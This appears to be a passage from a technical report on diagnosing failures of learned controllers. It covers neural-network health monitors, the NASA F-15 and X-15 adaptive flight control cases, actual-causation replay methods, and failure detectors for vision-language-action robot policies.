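The monitor calculates three numbers at every iteration. The first is a running total of U that gives older values less weight, so it is high when the plant has recently tracked badly.

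The second is the identification error. Each stored identification network predicts the plant's output, and the monitor keeps a running total of each network's errors in which older errors count less. The index is the smallest of these totals. It is a residual like the one for the tank, except that the monitor compares the plant with several models. A low value means the plant behaves like the model with the smallest total.

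The third index measures how much the live networks have changed recently:

q(t) = ∫ e^(−k(t−τ)) [ |Δw_i(τ)| + |Δw_a(τ)| + |Δw_c(τ)| ] dτ, from t_s to t

The terms in the bracket are the sizes of the latest weight changes in the identification, action and critic networks. The exponential makes older changes fade at a rate set by k. The integral restarts at t_s, the time of the last switch to a stored set of networks, because a switch replaces all the weights in a single iteration. Without this reset, the index would include that very large change, which training did not cause, and the monitor would report divergence just after it had put a sound controller in place.

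### The decision rule

The monitor checks the controller first and diagnoses the plant only if the controller passes.

| Tracking error | Weight change | Smallest identification error | Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Not used | Training is stuck | Load the closest stored networks |
| High | Very high | Not used | Training is diverging | Load the closest stored networks |
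| High | Moderate | Low | Abrupt plant fault, already known | Load the networks stored for it |
| High | Moderate | High | Abrupt plant fault, new | Let the controller learn |
| Low | Not used | High | Gradual plant fault, or a new fault just mastered | Leave a gradual fault to the controller; store the networks for a new one |
| Low | Not used | Low | Known condition under control | None |

When a fault changes the plant, tracking gets worse, and the larger errors drive larger training steps. In a healthy controller, the weights then change at a moderate rate until the controller has adapted. If tracking is poor and the weights hardly move, the controller is no longer learning from its errors. To reduce false alarms, the monitor reports a malfunction only after this pattern has persisted for a set time.

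Both controller diagnoses require a high tracking error, so the monitor reports nothing if the weights start to diverge while the plant still tracks well. De Lima and Yen claim that the monitor detects malfunctions before the plant loses stability, which can be true even if some performance is lost first.

### The simulation

De Lima tested the monitor on a simulated plant with two commands, two outputs and three internal state variables. The reference signals repeated every 500 iterations with random changes in amplitude. Tracking counted as satisfactory when the mean error over a cycle was below 0.001. At the start, the bank held only the networks for the healthy plant. Each fault added nonlinear terms to the plant's equations.

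| Iterations | Plant | Outcome with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15,000 | Healthy | Known condition |
| 15,000–25,000 | Abrupt fault 1 | New fault; mastered and stored at 18,475 |
| 25,000–35,000 | Healthy | Recognised after 247 iterations; tracking restored after 734 |
| 35,000–45,000 | Gradual fault | Classified as gradual; tracking stayed satisfactory |
| 45,000–55,000 | Abrupt fault 1 again | Recognised after 479 iterations; tracking restored after 659 |
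| 55,000–65,000 | Abrupt fault 2 | Used to test stuck and diverging training |

The stored networks shortened recovery. When the plant returned to its healthy state at iteration 25,000, the controller took 1,659 iterations to recover without the monitor, more than twice as long as with it. When fault 1 came back, the monitor cut the recovery time by 73 per cent by reusing a solution the controller had found on its own during the first occurrence.

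The first diagnosis was briefly wrong. At iteration 15,002, the tracking error had crossed its threshold but the identification error had not, which indicates a known fault, so the monitor triggered a switch to stored networks. At 15,005, the identification error crossed its threshold too, and the diagnosis changed to a new fault. The mistake did almost no harm because the bank contained only the healthy plant's networks, and the controller had barely changed from them. The same mistake could do more harm once a controller had learned something that a switch would erase.

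To produce the malfunctions, de Lima changed the learning rates just as fault 2 began. Raising them a thousandfold made the training diverge. Without the monitor, the outputs reached the order of 1,000 within 42 iterations, and de Lima stopped the run. With the monitor, the alarm came after 17 iterations. The monitor loaded the healthy plant's networks, which had the smallest identification error in the bank, and the controller learned to handle fault 2 within 987 iterations of the change.

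Drastically lowering the learning rates simulated stuck training. Without the monitor, the controller kept a large tracking error and hardly improved. The monitor detected the problem only after 1,256 iterations, then loaded networks closer to a good solution, and the error fell over time.

The difference in speed is partly deliberate. In a later chapter, de Lima tunes an extended version of the monitor in which the weight-change index can rise and fall at different rates. The threshold for divergence is ten times the highest value in healthy training, and the index rises to the latest weight change without delay. But it falls by at most 0.07 per cent per iteration, so it takes about 990 iterations to halve. A healthy network's weights can also change little during an easy part of the reference signal, so de Lima makes the monitor wait for at least three full cycles before it can conclude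 that training has stopped. A stuck controller does less damage per iteration than a diverging one, but a plant that cannot tolerate poor tracking for three cycles would need another safeguard.

### What the test leaves open

De Lima produced the malfunctions by changing the learning rate, which makes the test easier than it looks. Each training step is the learning rate multiplied by a slope calculated from the errors, so cutting the rate directly reduces the weight change and raising it increases the change. The simulation shows that the monitor responds correctly to very small and very large weight changes, but not that training which gets stuck or diverges for other reasons always produces them. The index adds up the sizes of the changes, whatever their direction, so a network that the reference signal pushes back and forth around a poor solution could show moderate change indefinitely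 and pass as healthy.

A more basic ambiguity arises if the damaged plant can no longer follow the reference, for example because an actuator has failed and no other can replace it. A healthy controller would settle on the best commands still available and stop changing, while the tracking error stayed high. The rule would indicate stuck training although the fault is in the plant. De Lima excludes this case by designing the controller for plants that keep enough redundancy to remain controllable. An engineer could check for it by testing whether any command moves the output in the required direction.

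Sensor faults are also outside the design. De Lima counts actuator faults as plant faults and leaves sensor faults to separate methods. If a sensor suddenly starts to read high, the relation between commands and measured outputs changes, and the monitor could class this as a new plant fault. The controller would then learn to bring the false reading to the reference, and the monitor would store the result as a success.

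The order of the checks causes a further delay. If the plant fails after the monitor has found a controller malfunction, the monitor cannot diagnose the plant until it has dealt with the controller. De Lima proposes merging the two sets of checks but leaves that for later work. The results also come only from a simulation.

### Why the rule fails for a frozen network

Most learned controllers in this report stop learning before they go into service. Their weights stay fixed, so the weight-change index is always zero. De Lima's rule would then classify any high tracking error as stuck training. Because the rule checks the controller first, it would never diagnose an abrupt plant fault.

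The rule would misdiagnose the faults in the tank example. With a blocked valve or a leak, the level settles 10 centimetres low while the network's weights stay constant, so the rule would prescribe new weights, which would fix neither fault. If the gauge reads 10 centimetres too high, the rule would detect no fault, because the measured level is on target.

In a frozen network, a weight change can only mean that something has corrupted or replaced the weights, as in the tank's last case. Failure detectors for these networks, such as those on robot arms, therefore have to use other signals.

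### NASA's F-15: weights that grew for the wrong reason

In 2006, NASA began flight tests of a neural controller that learned in flight on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the design. A conventional controller used a simplified aerodynamic model to calculate the control-surface positions that would produce the response the pilot asked for. An error-correcting loop made up for small inaccuracies in the model. Three neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections for large errors, such as those caused by damage to the aircraft.

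Each network was a weighted sum of six to ten inputs. Every 0.0125 seconds, the learning rule adjusted the weights based on the remaining error and the inputs. The system had no identification network, so it corrected errors without a model of what had failed.

In a test of the controller, software created an interface fault by holding the left stabilator at a fixed angle. The stabilators are tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With one frozen, a pitch command produced half the expected pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft.

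Pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where higher numbers are worse. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the average rating with the frozen stabilator was 4 without the neural networks and 5 with them. One pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. The researchers caution that a definitive rating would need more data. With the networks, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response get out of phase.

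Burken and colleagues traced the problem to a growing weight. Each network received the output of the error-correcting loop as an input, and that output depended on the same error that drove the learning. The output and the error usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction only. A delay of four or five control frames, about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, between the neural networks and the flight computer made this worse. Whenever the pilot moved the stick, the delay produced a tracking error that no correction could remove, and the weight grew. A larger weight made the controller react more strongly, until it oscillated, which added to the error and made the weight grow faster. Eventually the oscillation continued even when the pilot was no longer giving a command.

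De Lima's index might have flagged this as divergence, since the error and the weight rose together. But it would not have identified the cause, a combination of a badly chosen input and a delay between two computers. Bosworth notes in slides on the programme that the pilot's adaptation interacted with the system's. He also reports that the weights generally moved in the correct direction, so the direction of learning alone would not have revealed the problem.

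Two of the aircraft's safeguards would have made the index harder to interpret. The engineers limited how large each weight could become. A diverging weight stops changing when it reaches its limit, and de Lima's rule would then indicate a stuck controller instead of a diverging one. The engineers also added a dead zone, a range of small errors that the learning ignored, so that the networks would not keep adapting to a healthy aircraft. They set it at 120 per cent of the errors seen in simulations of a healthy aircraft.

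One roll dead zone was too wide for the damaged aircraft. Most of the adaptation happened in about the first two seconds after the failure. Later, as the oscillation developed, that part of the roll network responded to very little of its input. Again the error was large and the weights hardly changed, but here the software was discarding the error before the network could learn from it. De Lima had argued that nobody can choose the size of a dead zone by experiment in advance when the faults are unknown.

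The redesigned controller dropped the troublesome input, used simpler dead zones and learned more slowly. In flight with control-surface failures, it performed significantly better than both the earlier version and the aircraft with no adaptation.

The neural networks ran on a single research processor, while limits and safety monitors ran on the aircraft's flight-critical computer, so a fault in the research processor could not disable the safeguards. But a shutdown by a safety monitor did not identify the cause. According to Bosworth, the only shutdowns that occurred followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

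### The controller's corrections as evidence

An adaptive controller that works well can hide damage from the pilot, much as integral action hid the tank's leak, until a manoeuvre requires more than the remaining control surfaces can deliver. Spirkovska, Iverson and Poll (2005), in *Inductive Learning Approaches for Improving Pilot Awareness of Aircraft Faults*, used the controller's corrections to reveal such faults. They worked at NASA's Ames Research Center with a neural flight controller on a simulated airliner similar to a Boeing 757.

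Two pilots flew the healthy aircraft in the simulator, and a program grouped about 30 minutes of their data into clusters. Each data point contained the roll, pitch and yaw commands, their rates of change, and the controller's effective stick and pedal positions. In later flights, the program found the closest healthy cluster and measured how far the three effective positions were from it. These three distances, used as residuals, indicated how much extra correction the controller was applying in roll, pitch and yaw for a given manoeuvre.

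A second program learned which pattern of residuals went with which fault. The training flights covered the ailerons, elevators, horizontal stabiliser and rudder, each either stuck at some angle or responding too weakly. Some of these faults have identical effects. For example, a surface that has lost all response at the neutral position behaves like one stuck there. Spirkovska and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, but the system appeared able to detect a failed surface and identify the type of fault.

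This method depends on a healthy controller. If the neural network diverged, its corrections would also fall outside the healthy clusters. Because the fault classes covered only control surfaces, the second program could then misdiagnose the divergence as a fault in a working rudder. Checking the controller before the plant, as De Lima does, would guard against this.

### The X-15 accident

Adaptive controllers hid faults long before they contained neural networks. The third of NASA's X-15 rocket planes had a Honeywell MH-96 control system, which adjusted its own gains (how strongly the control surfaces responded to an error). It maintained a small oscillation in the actuator loop, raised the gains while the oscillation was small, and lowered them when it grew. In 65 flights, pilots generally didn't notice failures in the controller's electronics, because spare channels and the gain adjustment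 compensated for them.

According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the X-15 went out of control on 15 November 1967 at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. It broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a review by the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, describes the crash as the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

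Adams reported that the controls felt "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later he reported that he was in a spin. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Because this oscillation began after the spin, it cannot have caused the spin, although it could have prevented a recovery from the dive.

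Later investigators have studied both the controller and the aircraft. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* concentrates on the electrical system, while *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* analyses the aircraft's dynamics together with the MH-96 and examines what might have happened under other conditions.

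## Replaying a failure with a different controller

After an accident like the X-15's, investigators want to know what would have happened if one part had behaved differently. They can test this in a simulator by rerunning the episode from the same starting state with a different controller. If the new run succeeds, they still need a definition of cause, and usually more than one extra run, before they can blame the original controller.

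### Actual causation

An actual cause is the cause of one particular event, not a general rule such as "smoking causes cancer". The simplest test, from the philosopher David Lewis, is that A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard cases in which this test fails. In the first, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw does not count as a cause under the test. In the second, two arsonists drop matches in a forest, and either match alone would have started the fire, so neither match counts as a cause.

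Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting the investigator hold some other facts fixed while changing the suspected one. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) requires those other facts to keep their actual values. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because taking it away doesn't save the bottle whatever actual facts we hold fixed. The earlier versions also allow facts to be held at values they didn't have. If the second arsonist had dropped nothing, the first match would have determined whether there was a fire, so each match is a cause by itself. Under the 2015 version, only the two matches together are a cause.

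All versions share three conditions. The suspected facts and the outcome must both have happened. Changing the suspected facts, with the permitted others held fixed, must change the outcome. No smaller part of the suspected facts may meet the first two conditions. The earlier versions also check that the imagined values do not change the outcome unless the suspected facts change too.

If a car has a severed brake line and a network that never commands braking, repairing only one of these faults would not stop the car. As in the arsonists example, either fault alone is enough to cause the failure.

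### Searching for a controller that would have succeeded

*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) applies an early version of the definition to learned controllers. A network's weights are too numerous and too hard to interpret to serve as the facts in a causal model, so the paper uses the network's input-output behaviour instead. The method assumes an exact, deterministic simulator and a fixed starting state.

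The program divides the ranges of inputs and outputs into cells and replaces the network with a table that lists one output cell for each input cell. It keeps halving the cells until the table fails in the simulator just as the network did. Then it draws tables at random, with every output equally likely in every entry, and simulates each one until a run succeeds. Finally, it moves the successful table back towards the original in small steps, keeping a step only if the run still succeeds. It reports the original outputs in the entries that still differ as the actual cause, and the altered table as the repair.

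They tested this on the mountain car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first climb the left-hand hill to gain speed. In each step its velocity changes by

0.0015 × command − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

with a command between −1 and 1. The network had to bring the car from rest at position −0.5 to position 0.45 in under 110 steps, and it failed. The program divided position into 18 ranges and velocity into 14, which makes 252 input cells, and divided the command into 20 output cells. The random search found three tables that reached the target. Shrinking the first of them left 153 of the 252 entries changed and took 880 operations, nearly all of the 83 minutes going on simulation. All three shrunken repairs got the car up the hill.

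The 153 changes are more than the minimum. A run of under 110 steps uses at most 110 entries of the table, and entries that the car never uses can't affect a run without randomness. At least 43 of the changes could therefore have been reversed with no effect. The program probably missed them because it tries each reversal only once, and a change needed at first can become unnecessary when later reversals alter the car's route. Lu and colleagues offer a proof that the result is minimal, but it assumes that the search would have found any smaller repair. The number of changes is not a count of errors in the network.

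The repair also covers one starting state. Lu and colleagues note that the altered controller may fail from others.

### When the search finds nothing

If every random table fails, the program reports how rare successful tables must be. To support the claim that at most a share *p* of all tables would succeed, it needs

N = (1/p − 1)z²

failures in a row, where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, N is 3,838. (This is a worked figure, since the mountain-car search succeeded.) Put another way, if one table in a thousand worked, the chance of drawing 3,838 failures in a row would be about 2 per cent. Lu and colleagues take such a result to suggest that the cause lies in the environment, in another component, or in the suspected controller together with another component.

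The statistics are correct, but they only weakly support that reading. The mountain car has 20²⁵² possible tables, a 328-digit number, and a thousandth of that is still a 325-digit number. Lu and colleagues concede that a small share of a huge space can contain very many repairs.

Random tables are also a poor sample of sensible controllers. Suppose a task needs a push in the right direction in 30 particular cells, and a random entry provides it half the time. Then about one table in a billion works, and 3,838 samples will almost certainly all fail, even if the original network was wrong in only one of the 30 cells and correcting that entry would have saved the run. Trying small variations of the original controller first would catch such a case.

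### Why a working repair does not prove a controller fault

The tank from the worked example shows the opposite error. With a partly blocked valve and a sound network, its level settles at 0.90 metres. Suppose the requirement is to stay within 5 centimetres of 1.0. A search over altered controllers could find this one:

u = 0.7 + 2(1.0 − measured h)

The new rule holds the blocked tank at exactly 1.0 metre. By the causal definition, the network's original outputs therefore helped cause the low level, even though it was the valve that broke. If engineers install the new rule and a mechanic later clears the valve, the level will settle at 1.10 metres.

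A successful repair shows that the controller could have prevented the failure. Whether the controller was at fault also depends on what it was supposed to do, which the causal definition doesn't specify. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) similarly notes that a method for repairing robot tasks can find an intervention that works without pinpointing the root cause.

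In a real case, the redesigned neural controller on NASA's F-15 flew better with failed control surfaces than the first version did, so a better controller could compensate for a known fault elsewhere. Unlike the tank's network, which was not required to handle a blocked valve, the F-15 controller was built specifically to cope with such failures, so the first version's poor handling of them was also a controller fault.

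The replay also depends on the accuracy of its simulator. If the simulated valve is healthy, the original network holds the simulated tank at 1.0 metre, and there is no failure for a different controller to correct. Like any residual, that disagreement with the log is useful evidence.

Engineers can adjust a simulated fault until the simulator reproduces the log, but they may have chosen the wrong fault. The blocked valve and the leak both give a resting level of 0.90 metres, but they differ in how fast a controller could refill the tank from 0.50 to 0.95 metres. With the valve fully open, the leaking tank reaches 0.95 metres in 15 minutes, while the tank with the blocked valve has reached only 0.93 metres after 20. If the valve was blocked, an investigator who assumed a leak would criticise the controller for missing a 20-minute deadline that no controller could have met.

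### Exchanging the controller and the plant

A fairer test swaps the controller and the plant, one at a time. It needs a reference controller, which does what the actual one was supposed to do, and a nominal plant, which is a simulation of the plant in its normal condition. The actual controller has already failed on the actual plant. The reference controller must succeed on the nominal plant, because otherwise the task may be impossible or the reference unsuitable. The diagnosis then depends on the two mixed runs, which pair the actual controller with the nominal plant and the reference controller with the actual plant. The last column gives the tank levels, with a tolerance of 5 centimetres.

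| Actual controller, nominal plant | Reference controller, actual plant | What the pattern supports | Tank example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | A controller fault | Network with offset: 0.90, then 1.00 |
| Succeeds | Fails | A fault or disturbance outside the controller that the reference cannot overcome | Blocked valve: 1.00, then 0.90 |
| Fails | Fails | Two faults, each enough to cause failure | Offset and blocked valve: 0.90, then 0.90 |
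| Succeeds | Succeeds | A failure that needed both parts as they were | Blocked valve, reference with integral action: 1.00, then 1.00 |

The diagnosis of the blocked valve depends on which reference controller is used in the replay. A reference that follows the network's intended rule leaves the level at 0.90, which suggests that the valve is at fault. A reference with integral action brings the level back to 1.0, so the network looks inadequate. Engineers should therefore establish what the controller was required to handle before they run the comparison. Otherwise, they can get either answer by choosing the reference.

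When both mixed runs succeed, the cause may be a mismatch, as with the trailer on the motorway, or a plant fault that a better controller would have compensated for. Two small faults can also combine to cause the failure. Suppose the tank's tolerance is 15 centimetres. The offset and the blockage each leave the level at 0.90 metres, within tolerance, but together they lower it to 0.80. Replacing either part makes the run succeed, although both are faulty.

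A plant fault can also go unnoticed in the first row. If the reference controller has integral action, it will hide a blocked valve, and the engineers may correct the network's offset without ever checking the valve.

The test cannot distinguish some fault origins from each other. A gauge that reads high stays with the actual plant, so it gives the same pattern as the blocked valve. Swapping the sensors and actuators separately as well would isolate the gauge fault but raise the number of combinations from four to sixteen. Corrupted weights and bad training both fall in the first row, and telling them apart still requires recomputing the logged commands with the archived network.

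The harder practical problem is finding a reference controller to compare with a learned one. An older rule-based controller, like the one BCOOLER replaced, is one candidate if it could do the task that failed.

### Keeping the controller and changing its surroundings

Elimelech and colleagues instead kept a neural controller fixed and altered the track on which its simulated car had crashed. For each of 32 crashes, on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, their program removed obstacles and searched for the smallest set that still produced the crash. The median set had two obstacles on the simplest tracks and three on the most crowded.

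The program counts a crash as reproduced only if the car hits the same obstacle as before. Removing one obstacle can send the car into a different one, and a program that recorded only whether the car crashed would count the second crash as a reproduction of the first. The program also leaves out obstacles that the car's sensor had not yet observed when the car crashed.

Trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulations on the tracks with 15 obstacles. A faster version ranks each obstacle by its degree of responsibility, which is one divided by the size of the smallest actual cause that includes it. An obstacle that causes the failure alone scores 1, and each of two obstacles that cause it only together scores 1/2. When 200 random trials were used to estimate the scores, the median fell to 399 simulations, and the explanations stayed as small.

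Such a set of obstacles is a triggering condition in the sense of ISO 21448, but finding it doesn't show whether the controller was at fault. If the three obstacles left room to pass, the controller steered badly. If they blocked the track, no controller could have got through. Finding out which happened requires running a different controller on the same track.

A follow-up by Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, moves obstacles as well as removing them, and considers how far each would have to move for the car to avoid the crash. In tests on two driving simulators, this guided the search better than counting obstacles alone. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) applies a similar idea to signals that vary over time. Its program alters the input to a simulated system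 until the failure disappears, then outputs a condition for success, such as that the acceleration of the car ahead never drops below −0.5 in the first five seconds.

### Dividing the effect of one decision

In many systems several agents act in turn, and changing one early decision can change all the later ones. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect of such a change into a part that passes through the agents' later decisions and a part that passes through the environment.

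Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI recommends treatments, a clinician can override them, and in this case the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82. To measure how much of that effect passes through later decisions, the program computes a mixed case. The patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but afterwards gets the treatments the clinician and the AI would have chosen if the patient had received vasopressors. The probability of success is then 0.374, so 45.6 per cent of the effect passes through the later decisions. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4 per cent, passes through the patient's condition.

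These percentages depend on the order of the changes. Giving the vasopressors while keeping the later treatments as recorded would generally produce a different split. In a second simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the effect through the agents and this alternative measure of the effect through the environment do not add up to the total, which is why they use the mixed case.

The Shapley value divides the agents' part further by averaging the difference each agent makes over every order in which the agents could be added. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the clinician's part correctly fell to zero as the clinician came to accept every recommendation. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these figures to apportion blame. A clinician who could not have predicted the AI's later responses would then carry 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision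 at step 10 instead of all of it.

The environment's part of an effect is the share of a decision's effect that reached the outcome through the environment. This share can be large even when the plant is healthy, so it does not by itself indicate a plant fault. In the second simulation, a language model instructs two trained agents that carry objects across a grid. Forcing one agent to pick up a different object had an effect that passed partly through the environment. Forcing the language model to order the same pick-up had the same total effect, but all of it passed through the agents, because an instruction moves nothing by itself. The grid was the same in both cases and had no fault.

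### Replaying the same luck

Unlike the mountain car example, sepsis treatment involves chance. A fair replay has to keep the random factors from the original episode the same and change only the decision, but those factors are never fully observed.

Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients, and a patient took the first and died. If both drugs cure the same half, the second would have failed too. If each drug cures exactly the patients the other doesn't, the second would have saved this one. Trials of the two drugs would give the same results in either case, so the chance that the second drug would have saved this patient could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

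Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that outcomes have a fixed order and better luck never leads to a worse outcome, whatever the decision. In the drug example, the answer is 0 because of this assumption, not because of the trials. For the sepsis simulator, they did not know the right order of outcomes, so they repeated the analysis with five other random orders and reached similar conclusions. This tests whether the conclusions depend on the order chosen, but not whether a valid order exists.

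They also suggested replacing single answers with ranges. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate such ranges for decisions by a single agent, covering every causal model that fits the known probabilities and meets their assumptions. Their *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for error in probabilities estimated from limited data, then looks for the fewest changed actions that would have reached a required expected result under all the remaining models. The ranges depend on two assumptions about how outcomes can change. Without these assumptions, the ranges tend to widen to 0 to 100 per cent.

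*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses learned models that take an observed episode and predict what other actions would have led to under the same randomness. It trains agents with these predictions, which separate the effect of an action from luck. The models were easier to learn than ordinary ones where the surroundings are harder to predict than the changes an action makes. That could help with replays of plants too complicated to simulate in full, but the paper did not test the approach for diagnosis.

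A model learned from past data has the same weakness as the simulator with the healthy valve. If the plant broke during the episode, the earlier data came from a plant that behaved differently, and the true outcome may fall outside even the widest range the model predicts.

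## Robot arms run by learned policies

A robot hand's grip on an object is hard to simulate accurately enough for a replay, because it depends on friction, the object's shape and exactly where the fingers touch it. De Lima's weight-change index doesn't work either, because the policies that run these arms usually have fixed weights. Researchers have instead looked for evidence in the policy's inputs, plans and internal activity, and in the arm's sensors.

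### From camera images to arm movements

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers start from a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on recorded demonstrations of robot tasks. Many robots have one camera overlooking the scene and another on the wrist. Some policies also receive proprioception, the arm's measurements of its own state, such as joint positions.

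The policy plans short sequences of future actions, called chunks. Jo, Kwon and colleagues used chunks of eight actions in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026). Each action has seven numbers, of which three shift the hand, three turn it, and one sets the gripper. Typically, the robot carries out the first part of a chunk, and then the policy plans again from new images.

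These models have success rates of 80 to 90 per cent on tasks from their training and 30 to 60 per cent on new ones, according to *SAFE* (2025), a paper by Qiao Gu and colleagues that presents a failure detector of the same name. Most of the tests below use OpenVLA, Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, or NVIDIA's GR00T, often on a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO.

### Why the arm dropped the cup

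Suppose the arm lifts a cup towards a shelf and the cup falls halfway.

| Possible cause | Kind of fault | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The network misjudges the cup's position and grips only the rim | Controller fault: computes as trained, wrong for the situation | The image is sound, but the hand goes to the wrong place |
| The network opens the gripper too soon | Controller fault: computes as trained, wrong for the situation | The log has an "open" command in mid-air |
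| Worn finger pads let the cup slip | Interface fault | The command stays at "closed" while the cup slides |
| Somebody has knocked the scene camera | Interface fault | A fixed mark on the table has moved in the image |
| Somebody nudged the cup as the fingers closed | None (disturbance) | The video shows the cup moving before contact |
| The cup is heavier than any in training | Mismatch | The grip and the pads are normal, but the cup's weight is not |

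A miss caused by the knocked camera is easy to confuse with misjudgement by the network. If the camera is 1.5 metres from the cup and turns by one degree, the cup appears about 2.6 centimetres from its true position. Unless the wrist camera corrects the error, the hand may miss by about that much. Recomputing the network's output from the logged images would not show which of the two caused the miss.

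Several things can go wrong in one attempt, so labelling failures requires a rule for choosing among them. The reviewers in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) assign the failure to the original error, not to its later consequences. They treat an error as recovered if the robot completes the affected step within its next three replanning attempts. If the arm fumbles the cup, grips it again and then drops it at the shelf, the label is a placing failure.

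### Detectors that predict failure

SAFE reads the features in the policy's last layer, which are the numbers the network turns into an action. Gu and colleagues plotted these features for many runs and found that runs of different tasks entered the same region when they began to fail. They then trained a small network to convert the features into a single failure score, using runs labelled only as successes or failures. SAFE raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses scores from successful runs to keep the expected rate of false alarms below a chosen limit.

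SAFE was tested on some tasks kept out of its training. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the unfamiliar simulated tasks, the better version of SAFE averaged 0.78, and the best earlier method 0.74. SAFE again did best on data from a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks.

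In tests on a real robot, SAFE raised one alarm after the policy stopped moving the arm and another after an object slipped out of the gripper. The first suggests a controller fault and the second could come from a worn gripper pad, but SAFE outputs the same kind of score for both. The failures arose during ordinary attempts, and the tests included no deliberately broken joint or camera.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that combines two signals. The first comes from out-of-distribution detection, which here means checking whether an observation differs from those in a set of successful runs. The check uses a small network with fixed random weights and a second network that is trained to reproduce the first one's output on the successful runs. The two outputs diverge when an observation is unfamiliar.

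Novelty alone is a poor sign of failure, because policies often cope with a new object or layout. One earlier novelty detector raised an alarm in about three quarters of the successful runs. FIPER therefore also measures how uncertain the policy is. The policies it monitors generate plans partly at random, so FIPER can draw many plans for the same observation and calculate their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Variance would be misleading because a policy that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right produces very different plans without being uncertain about either route.

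FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals have been high over a short period. It needs only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks, with changes such as different block sizes or a twisted rope. It detected 91 per cent of failures, on average 30 per cent of the way through the time allowed, but it also raised an alarm in 35 per cent of successful runs. When either signal alone could trigger an alarm, it detected every failure but also flagged 95 per cent of successful runs.

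An unfamiliar image is some evidence of a mismatch, but a dirty or displaced camera also makes images unfamiliar. FIPER's tests changed the objects and the scene but not the hardware, so they do not show whether its signals could distinguish these causes.

An older approach compares successive plans. If the policy plans eight actions and carries out four, the remaining four should roughly match the start of the next plan. Sentinel, a monitor published by Christopher Agia and colleagues in 2024, measures this consistency and also uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether the task is progressing. Its consistency score originally required 256 sampled plans at each step. In SAFE's tests, sampling even ten plans instead of one made one VLA more than twice as slow. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids the extra sampling by comparing plans that the policy has already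 produced. It also checks whether the last-layer features are unusual compared with the training data, and needs no failed runs.

Inconsistent plans do not identify the cause either. If somebody nudges the cup, a healthy policy should change its plan.

### Broken cameras and joints

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, deliberately introduced camera faults by giving π0.5 and GR00T either black images or a single frozen image from one of the two cameras. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs for π0.5 with proprioception, when the fault was present from the start.

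| Camera fault | Task succeeded | Moved another object | Force above 100 N for at least five steps | Joint exceeded its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

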